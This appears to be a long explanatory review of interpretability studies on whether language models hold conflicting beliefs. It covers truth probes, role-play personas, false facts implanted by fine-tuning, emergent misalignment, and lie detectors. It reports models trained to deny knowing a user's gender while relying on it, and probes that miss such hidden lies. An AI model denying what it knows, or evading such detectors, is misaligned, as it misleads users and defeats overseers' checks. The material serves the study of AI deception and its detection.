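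Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly without interference. They then added false claims, attributed the claims to different sources, or told the model whom to trust. The table gives the median difference between the two scores for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A positive difference means the true answer scored higher.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
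|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| a neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| the false claim, without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| the false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| the false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| the false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| the false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

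A neutral mention of New York had much less effect than the claim that it is the capital, so the score doesn't just reflect which words are in the prompt. The source of the claim also mattered, more for Gemma than for Llama. The results were similar but weaker on a second task, in which the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

The difference between the scores predicted the final answer in 90 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for counting how often each answer appeared in the model's written reasoning. The method also finds answers the model later rejects. In 64 percent of cases where a model resisted the false claim, the false answer was strongly encoded during the reasoning but left no trace in the next-token scores by the time the model answered.

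To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers took an activation that decoded as the answer the model had not chosen and added it to later activations at regular intervals. They counted this as a success if it shifted the gap between the two answers' next-token scores in the intended direction. Success rates ranged from 66.7 to 85.4 percent, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting.

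These figures are easy to misread because a shift in the gap need not change the answer, and a random disturbance should move the gap in the right direction about half the time. With a slightly stronger intervention, the answer itself changed in 28 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent for random noise and 6.5 percent for an activation unrelated to either answer. When the researchers made the model reproduce its original reasoning word for word, so that only the activations differed, 19 percent of answers still changed. The decoded states therefore influence the answer, but usually not enough to change it.

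### The conflict score

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define conflict as a state in which two competing answers are both dominant, and about equally so. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of layers at a given token from which each answer can be decoded, the score is

c = φ₁ · φ₂ · (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|).

For shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018, which is one-fifteenth as large, although one of the answers is much easier to decode. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

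They calculated this score for Llama on 300 questions, each with a false claim and a rule for settling conflicts. In one version of the prompt, the rule was to treat the user as authoritative. In the other, the rule was for the model to trust its own knowledge.

| Rule in the prompt | Adopted the false claim, lowest third of conflict scores | Adopted the false claim, highest third |
|---|---|---|
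| Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

Llama followed the rule more often when the conflict score was high, whichever rule it was given. The much smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. At high conflict scores, it adopted the user's claim more often under one rule (41 percent, up from 28) and less often under the other (30 percent, down from 35). The researchers couldn't run the comparison on Gemma because it adopted the user's claim every time the prompt told it to.

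These results suggest that the models may track their internal conflict and rely more on the rule when that conflict is high. The drop from 11 to 7 percent is small, but the difference between the two rules was statistically significant, and the evidence was stronger when the comparison used the same questions for both.

In a further experiment, the researchers took cases in which Llama had given the true answer and raised the conflict score directly by adding activations that encoded both answers. This changed the final answer in 10.3 percent of responses when the rule favored the user and in 1.4 percent when it favored the model's own knowledge. They argue that steering alone can't explain the difference, because the intervention was the same in both conditions. But a model that still answers "Paris" after an instruction to trust the user may already be close to answering "New York", so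 the same intervention would change its answer more often even if nothing in the model tracked conflict. Comparing only cases in which the two answers had started equally far apart would help separate these explanations.

The models could also report, to some extent, how dominant an answer was. After seeing 30 questions labeled low, medium or high, Gemma and Llama chose the right label for new questions about facts 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Each predicted its own labels better than the other model's. When the researchers inserted an activation for the false answer, the share of "high" labels Gemma gave that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have been reading the inserted content in the ordinary way, without a separate process that monitors its states.

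### Two cities without a contradiction

These experiments decode a concept, such as Paris, which the model does not necessarily treat as the answer. The decoded text usually describes the city and rarely says that Paris is the answer. Even "not Paris" would count in favor of Paris, although negated mentions made up only 0.23 percent of almost ten million decoded texts.

Now suppose someone asks the model whether Paris or New York is farther north. It has to represent both cities to answer, so the shares could again be 0.6 and 0.5 and the score 0.27, even though nothing conflicts. In the experiments, the two concepts conflict only because the question "What is the capital of France?" allows just one of them as an answer. The researchers know about this relation between the question and the answers, but the formula does not include it. They left the pronoun task out of this analysis for a related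 reason. Its candidates are often closely connected, like an iPod and Apple, so a high score might show only that the two concepts are hard to tell apart.

The score therefore measures competition rather than conflict. Both states are measured in a single run of a single model, often at a single token, so there is little doubt that they occur together. The steering results also show that both affect the answer. But the results don't identify two propositions that can't both be true, or provide evidence that the model believes them. To illustrate their method, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues imagine a model reasoning that the user claims New York is the capital, but that it knows the capital is Paris. That reasoning is consistent, even though it would make both cities easy to decode.

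### Two biographies of one person

In the BBC case, the false answer comes from the prompt, but a model can also learn both answers during training. To create such cases, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The names are random strings, so the models could not have seen them before.

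Pham and colleagues continued training four small models on all these biographies. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting ones. They then gave the models the start of a biography and had them fill in the university or employer.

The models learned the two planted answers about equally well. On average, GPT-2 XL gave one answer a probability of 0.43 and the other 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly split. The researchers also worded each prompt in five ways. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two answers ranked first for at least one wording for 49 percent of the people, compared with 65 to 69 percent in the other models.

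Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the two answers compete. This method applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the comparison copy's predictions grew more certain still, while those of the copy with contradictory biographies became less certain. The other models showed a similar pattern. This suggests that the competition arises and is settled in the last few layers. However, the logit lens can detect only information already in the form of a next-word prediction, so both facts might be present earlier in another form.

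The researchers also tried to make each model switch from the answer in the second biography to the one in the first. In one method, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with the output from the comparison copy. In another, they amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted. They then repeated this for real people, places and events, using texts with some facts replaced by false ones. The table shows how often the answer switched.

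| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real entities | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Both interventions worked less well on real entities than on invented people in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the original training data, which they did not control. Real names appear in that data many times and in many contexts, so it is harder to find components that support only one of the answers. When they discarded heads that contributed strongly to both answers, an average of 7 to 14 heads per case remained for invented people but only 5 to 11 for real entities.

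Pham and colleagues also looked for a common set of heads that resolves such conflicts. Replacing the output of heads that were important in at least half of the cases changed at most 52 percent of answers about invented people and 29 percent about real entities. They therefore think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve each fact and that the prompt determines which fact becomes the answer, although they don't rule out a shared mechanism.

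This is better evidence of a lasting conflict than the BBC case, because both answers remain available in the same weights and changing the wording is enough to bring out either. But it isn't clear that the two propositions conflict. Many people attend two universities, so both biographies could be true unless the model represents each university as the only one Cavalli attended. One could check by asking the model, right after it names Ohfgrgr, whether Cavalli also studied at Ukopnwm.

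It is also unclear whether the model believes either biography. A model that only matched its training text would give the two answers roughly equal probabilities, and so would one with a single, coherent state of uncertainty about Cavalli. If the two answers are nearly tied, a small change in wording could put either one ahead. The heads that support only one answer suggest two states rather than one, but the study tested only how the model fills in the blank. If each answer also led the model to different conclusions about where Cavalli lived as a student and which reunions he might attend, it would be more plausible that the model uses both contents.

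### Readings that depend on the previous sentence

Two conflicting states are also different from one state that changes with the context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured how much a truth probe's reading of a sentence depends on the sentences before it. In one example, the prompt asks whether New York's shortest day is in December or June. It may then state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. Finally, it gives one of the two answers for the probe to judge.

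Relevant premises raised the readings for answers that the premises supported and lowered the readings for answers that they contradicted. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises gave supported answers an average of 0.78 and contradicted answers an average of 0.24. A probe trained on examples that included premises gave 0.92 and 0.10.

However, the readings also changed when the researchers replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or strings of random characters. For probes trained without premises, the change was typically about as large as with the real premises. For probes trained with premises, it was still roughly half as large.

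A model could take whatever the prompt asserts as given, or it could rely on its own assessment of a premise. To compare these, the researchers labeled the same premise "correct" in some prompts and "incorrect" in others. If the model relied only on its own assessment, the label should not change the reading of the answer. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the label made more difference after instruction training. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. In the BBC case, such a model might represent the claim about New York as true within the conversation, which could be acceptance rather than belief.

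None of these changes is a conflict on its own. Some of the test sentences describe pictures that the model can't see. "The children are wet" may be true of a picture of children playing in water and false of a picture of different children in a dry playground. Premises about the length of days in New York are evidence, so a reading that changes with them resembles a change of mind. If random characters, which aren't evidence, change the reading, either the model's assessment is unstable or the probe is detecting something else, such as whether any text precedes the sentence.

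The study does provide some evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. In Llama-2-13B, the researchers shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" along this direction. The probe's readings then fell for answers that the premise supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for answers that it contradicted. How the model processes an answer therefore depends partly on where the premise lies along this direction. But the researchers measured the effect along the same direction, not in the model's own answers, so it is unknown whether the shift would have changed what the model went on to do.

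Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day conversation is a more extreme case because it completely reversed the probe's readings. If the probe was tracking which reply the game called for, the readings before and during the game concern different questions. Showing a conflict would require evidence that the model relied on the false content as a fact about the world during the game and on the true content outside it.

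### A choice that nobody wrote down

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of twenty questions to study changes over a conversation. One model received ten numbers or ten named things and had to secretly choose one. Another model asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The main game continued without this exchange, so the model could not see its earlier replies to the researchers.

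The table shows the share of turns in which each model changed the item it named. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the figures are for versions without extended reasoning.

| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Most of the models drifted in every game. In the main game, the number GPT-4o named changed after more than 40% of the turns, but Luo and colleagues, using a model as a judge, found no contradictions among its answers. The drift stopped when the prompt stated the chosen item.

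Luo and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's internal beliefs or goals. But their evidence is the model's answers in the copied conversations, not its activations, and a simpler explanation is that the model never chose an item. It may have answered each question in a way that left several items possible, then picked one when the researchers asked. A person could play the game the same way, and a friend who interrupted twice might hear "a panda" and then "a polar bear" even though the player hadn't changed their mind.

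"I chose the panda at the start" and "I chose the polar bear at the start" can't both be true if the player chose only one animal. If the player chose none, both are false, and neither reply necessarily expresses a belief. The replies also come at different points in the game and in different copies of it, so even a model that believed what it said each time might just have replaced one belief with another.

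A training experiment also casts doubt on whether the named item guides the answers. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep the probabilities it assigned to the items close to those at the start of the game. The named number then changed after 14 percent of turns instead of 37 percent, but the answers in the main game still contradicted each other in every game. Training that instead rewarded particular replies to the researchers' question let the named number change nearly as often as before, after 32 percent of turns, but reduced the share of games with contradictory answers to 14 percent. If a hidden choice had been guiding the answers, making that choice more stable should have made the answers more consistent.

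A better test would look for the model's choice of animal before anyone asked about it. If a probe could read "panda" from the activations at the start of a game, and changing that state to "polar bear" changed the later answers about fur and habitat, the choice would be an internal state that the model used to answer. Researchers could then test whether that choice really drifts during the game.

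### The color of bananas

A model may use more than one mechanism for even a simple fact. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic found its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article quotes Anthropic researcher Josh Batson, who told *MIT Technology Review* that asking what a model really thinks can be like asking what a book really thinks when it praises pizza on one page and pasta on another.

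In an experiment that appears to come from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". The model answered both questions correctly. The researchers had expected it to retrieve the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

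Instead, they found two groups of attention heads that respond to how well the color and the fruit fit together. "Concordance heads" became more active for "yellow" and "banana", and led to features for plausible properties and correct answers. "Discordance heads" became more active for "red" and "banana", and led to features for false statements. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the model's answer to whether bananas are yellow changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing a single head's output could reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads, perhaps because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one is enough to reject it.

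The same heads helped the model judge whether sums were correct. For "18 + 5 = 23", the model seemed to use features for numbers that are five apart, without first working out the answer. People can similarly see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

This supports a more limited claim than the one in the article. Kamath and colleagues show how the model judges a statement about bananas, but they don't trace how it answers when someone asks what color bananas are, so they can't establish that the two mechanisms are unconnected. They also call their conclusion preliminary. They cite work on other models for the general difference between computing an answer and checking one. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found "consistency heads" in four small models. These heads respond to whether the result of a calculation matches the final answer. A check for matching numbers would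 miss an error when the same wrong number appears in both places, even in a model that can do the sum. Intervening on a few of the heads made the models better at noticing such errors.

Separate mechanisms can agree, as when one produces "yellow" and another approves "bananas are yellow", but damage or misleading input could affect one without the other and create a conflict. Separate mechanisms could also explain the BBC case without conflicting beliefs. The model might copy "New York" from the prompt, while the probe detects that "New York" and "capital of France" don't fit together.

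Batson's comparison with a book is right in that two passages can conflict without anyone believing both. But a model's states, unlike a book's sentences, help determine what it does next. Suppose a model always made bananas yellow when it wrote code to draw them, but marked yellow bananas as mistakes when it checked other people's drawings. If it kept doing both without learning anything new about bananas in between, there would be a good case that it was relying on two contents that can't both be true.

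## When the probe and the model's words differ

When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model may give "yes" a high probability even though a probe on its activations favors "no". The correct answer is "no", because Sting is a musician whose band was called the Police. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to discuss several earlier studies' suggestion that in such cases the model knows the answer but outputs a different one.

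If that were so, the model would be lying, but it would not have contradictory beliefs. Someone who lies by saying that Sting is a police officer believes only that he isn't one. A mismatch that comes from two conflicting beliefs need not involve dishonesty.

### Early mismatches

Liu and colleagues compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on the same models. Every question had two possible answers. The table shows the percentage each method got right.

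| Questions | GPT2-XL | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exams | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True or false claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the mismatches by confidence. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 in the Sting case. If the probe gives "no" 0.55, it has barely picked the right answer, and they call the model's reply a confabulation. If the probe gives "no" 0.95, they call the case "deception", in quotation marks because confident disagreement doesn't show that the model intended anything. They also found many questions on which the model was confidently right and the probe was unsure. Averaging the two probabilities therefore raised accuracy on the science questions from 88.6 to 90.5 percent for GPT-J.

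Confident contradictions were rare on the general and science questions and common only on the true-or-false claims, where the models' answers were about as accurate as guesses. Liu and colleagues used one wording per experiment and think a better one would probably have changed that result. The probes also had an advantage because they learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. After similar training, GPT2-XL's own answers beat the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims. Most of these mismatches therefore seem to reflect differences in certainty or training, and very few look like lies.

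### What each explanation predicts

GPT2-XL and GPT-J were not trained as assistants. A modern chatbot's words may also differ from the probe's reading because the chatbot is playing a character, going along with a user or hiding something. Researchers can test the possible explanations by steering the internal state that the probe reads, rephrasing the question or asking follow-up questions, because the expected results depend on the explanation.

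| Explanation | Steering | Rephrasing or a new setting | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | a small shift changes the answer | the answer varies without a clear pattern | the answers don't add up to one view |
| The model is lying | the lie changes with the belief | the lie stops when there is no reason for it | the model defends the lie but relies on the truth elsewhere |
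| The model is playing a role | the character's answer hardly changes | the answer lasts as long as the role | the model answers as the character would |
| The model is deferring to the user | the answer still follows the user | the answer reverses if the user takes the other side | the model drops the claim when the user does |
| The probe is wrong | answers don't change as a belief's would | the reading varies more than the answers | the answers fit what the model said |
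| The model holds two contents | some answers change and others don't | each answer returns in its own setting | the model draws conclusions from both, in different settings |

In Jayabahu's game, for example, a model that lies to its rival reports 0 when the secret bit is 1. If researchers changed its internal state from 1 to 0, it should report 1 to the rival. But a model playing a flat-earther should keep saying that the earth is flat, whatever its internal state represents about the earth's shape.

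The predictions for lying and role-play can overlap. A liar with a fixed cover story would repeat it even after a change of belief, and a spy plays a role in order to lie. Deference also depends on the claim. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi (2026) tried to persuade four models of 12 health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed a lot in how easily they changed their answers, but none moved much towards clearly false claims. Sokol and colleagues got models to agree that the earth is flat after several turns of personal and philosophical pressure, so a model that resists an expert's false claim may still give in to a persistent user.

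### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black examined role-play with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If a model that plays Darwin comes to represent his opinions as true, the statements he would have accepted should move towards "true" and the ones he would have rejected should not.

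They changed the models' character in five ways:

- A prompt described the persona's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave details of the persona's life without naming the person.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer replies that fit the description to its own usual ones, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.
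- Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. These models had no historical persona, so the researchers tested them on other falsehoods, such as denials of the Holocaust.

When asked who it was, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time with the descriptive prompt, 98 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning, and about half the time with 32 biographical details.

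A probe's raw scores are hard to compare across these conditions. Under the descriptive prompt, the scores of even simple, timeless truths fell by 2.38, and it is unlikely that the model had begun to doubt them all. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore put scores on a calibrated scale,

z = (score − mean false) / (mean true − mean false),

where the two means are the average scores of statements known to be false and known to be true. An average falsehood gets 0 and an average truth gets 1. Suppose that before fine-tuning these averages are −2 and 3, and the aether statement scores −0.1. Its calibrated score is (−0.1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 1.9/5 = 0.38. After fine-tuning, the averages are −1 and 3 and the statement scores 0.72, which gives 1.72/4 = 0.43. The raw score has risen by 0.82, but the statement has moved only 0.05 of the way from an average falsehood to an average truth. As with p earlier,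 0.43 doesn't mean that the model is 43 percent sure.

Persona fine-tuning produced an average lift of 0.05 in Llama. To see whether behavior also changed, the researchers made the model assert a false claim and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first model defended the claim. In another test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

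| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Lift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning looks like acting, because the model that spoke as Darwin usually withdrew his mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended true statements from the persona's era 65 percent of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge.

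### Why the two orderings differ

Emergent misalignment raised the probe's scores more than character training did, but character-trained models defended their claims slightly more often. This reversal may not mean much, because the rate for character training had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across personas, more than the gap of about six points between the two methods. The order of the methods on the test of reasoning from the claim is also the same as on the probe.

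The columns also cover different statements. The lift of 0.28 is an average for denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56 percent comes from 13 categories, including ordinary facts, where the lift was about 0.01. The misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, so their rate partly reflects a general reluctance to back down. The lifts are not quite comparable either, because the figure for character training comes from layer 30 and is a rise relative to the statements the persona would have rejected. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the character training lift was 0.201.

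Character training could also make a model defend claims more often without a matching change in belief. It rewards replies that fit the character, and a model playing Darwin convincingly would keep defending the aether when someone mentioned experts. But Llama defended only 13.5 percent of the false claims that the persona would have rejected, so the training did more than make it resist correction in general. The trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. Character training may therefore have changed some of what the model treats as true, but defending a claim is weak evidence of this on its own.

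The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast between acting and emergent misalignment. When each fine-tuning used 7,049 examples, Llama defended 3.3 percent of its false claims after a simpler form of character fine-tuning and 45.8 percent after emergent misalignment fine-tuning.

### A probe for a changed model

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false statements, so a probe fitted to the original model may miss part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the fine-tuned models. After persona fine-tuning, the old and new directions were nearly the same at layer 30, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after character training. At a similarity of 0.58, the old probe measures only 58 percent of a separation along the new direction.

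A retrained probe might pick up a different property that also separates the training sentences. To check this, the researchers applied the original probe and scale to the changed models. For denials of atrocities, the lift from emergent misalignment grew from 0.29 to 0.48, so the new probe had not created it. For character training, the effect at layer 56 shrank from 0.201 to 0.04. It rose to 0.39 when they kept the old direction but used the character-trained model to recalculate the two averages that set the scale. The change was therefore still detectable along the old direction, and the effect had looked small because of the old scale.

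The truth probes probably did not just detect what the persona would endorse. The direction for endorsement, mentioned earlier, is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, about as close to zero as for two random directions. A probe along the endorsement direction was 95 percent accurate. The truth probe also gave similar average scores to falsehoods the persona would accept (−1.10) and falsehoods it would reject (−0.97), compared with 0.41 for truths that people of the era knew.

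With prompting alone, scores fell less for false statements the persona accepted than for false statements it rejected, which might suggest a slight change of belief. However, in Llama, biographical details about other people produced about three quarters of this effect. Much of the effect seems to come from talk about people of the past in general, and little from adopting a particular person's opinions.

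### Lie detectors in a role

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, so the models had not written them. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected 8,916 responses that three models wrote, half as a helpful assistant and half as one of 15 characters who reject established facts. The characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician, a wizard from Harry Potter and a conspiracy theorist who answers that the moon landing was filmed on a set.

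They define a model's default belief as the position it consistently expresses as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they asked each question five times and discarded any that the assistant got wrong. They count a response that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if the model is playing a character, because users see the same falsehood either way.

This is a sensible target for a tool that flags falsehoods, but it is too broad as a definition of lying, because an actor who plays a flat-earther on stage doesn't lie to the audience. Using it as one also requires assuming that the assistant's consistent answers express beliefs and that the model keeps those beliefs while it speaks as someone else.

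The researchers tested eight earlier probes and adapted one to conversations. At first, each response followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by distinguishing the assistant's prompt from the conspiracy theorist's. The researchers then placed both the true and the false response after the same character prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is again chance.

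| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a conversation | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
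| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The new probe's mixed data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column explains many of the failures. Its test prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires square brackets, so the reply "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it. Most of the earlier probes scored "[11]" much higher, so they had learned to detect obedience at least as much as truth. The one exception had an inverted scale and did badly on other tests. Several probes also failed tests that made the false answer more probable with a quiz that awarded points for mistakes, or that gave the model a character who privately believed that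 7 × 6 = 13.

To train a better probe, von Klinski and colleagues combined true and false statements, their negations, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer "no" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The truthful "yes" then disobeys the instruction and is improbable, so the probe cannot use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth.

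Its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. Its scores on the characters are more impressive, averaging above 0.9 for all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, with 0.892 for the wizard. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the special tests but only 0.171 when both responses followed the same character prompt.

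These results show that a model's activations can still separate true statements from false ones while it plays a character who denies the truth. This isn't evidence that the model is trying to mislead anyone, because playing the character well would also require keeping track of what is true.

### Facts that researchers implant

Sometimes a model says something false because its beliefs have changed. Slocum and colleagues tried to make models believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They measured how deeply a model believed each claim by checking whether it used the claim in other tasks, still affirmed it under scrutiny, and represented it the way it represents real knowledge.

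They compared three methods: putting a persuasive description in the prompt, editing specific parts of the network, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. Editing worked poorly. After either prompting or training on documents, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs.

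When the researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, prompted models often dropped the claim, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. The document-trained models also kept it through four turns of debate with another model. Yet ordinary truth probes mostly classified the claims as true after either method. So even when a probe's result matches a model's words, the model may have accepted the claim only for the conversation.

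This seems to contradict the role-play study, in which prompts hardly moved false statements towards "true". The results probably differ because the prompts had different purposes. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts that argued for a particular claim, whereas a role-play prompt describing Darwin gives no evidence for the aether. The position of the statement doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues still found little movement when they placed it in the model's own turn, as Slocum and colleagues had done.

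In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained new probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. But even when a probe finds an implanted claim, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The artificial documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on traces of that difference.

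After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, one model used the law to solve physics problems. But when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. There was no sign that it was lying. If it kept doing both as the tasks alternated, this would be better evidence of two conflicting beliefs than a mismatch between a probe and the model's words, because both the law and its denial would guide what the model does.

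### Saying something without believing it

The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd although both halves could be true together. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it, and here the speaker then denies believing it. The second half conflicts with the act of asserting the first half, not with its content.

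A lie has the same structure, except that the liar keeps the second half private. To tell whether a model lied, one therefore has to know whether it was asserting its answer, as well as the truth conditions of the answer and of the model's internal state.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models recognize this. Like people, the models judged Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions. They accepted the same sentences more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as a comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 for ordinary sentences.

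Models thus distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud, at least when they judge someone else. They were less consistent when reasoning about the speaker's mind. Most answered that Robin should assert only what she believes, even if she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe and still can't believe it. By that rule, she could say that the walkway isn't safe, but not "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that she had said this sentence, many of the same models concluded that she might have good evidence that the walkway is safe and still be unable to believe it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models were recalling a rule about the paradox, which some models named in most of their reasoning. The study doesn't test what the models themselves believe or whether they follow the rule in their own assertions.

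### When a mismatch supports a charge of dishonesty

A model lies only if it believes, while it speaks, that what it says is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them met this condition. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it or learned the reply as a reflex.

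They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Some of these models assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when the user asked directly about their gender, it replied that it had no information. The translation shows the model relying on information that it denies having. In new situations where gender was relevant, models based on Qwen 3.6 27B relied 78 percent of the time on the gender they had learned.

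Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For two probes and a detector based on answers to unrelated questions, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Another model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that this reasoning exposed. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers must first detect the contrary belief some other way before they can label an answer as a lie, so the test leaves out the best-hidden lies.

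Deception requires still more than a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares some models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. For a model, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the prompt implies about the situation and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a user has just said she is a woman, a model can't mislead her by claiming not to know her gender, so a model that still claims this is probably following a habit.

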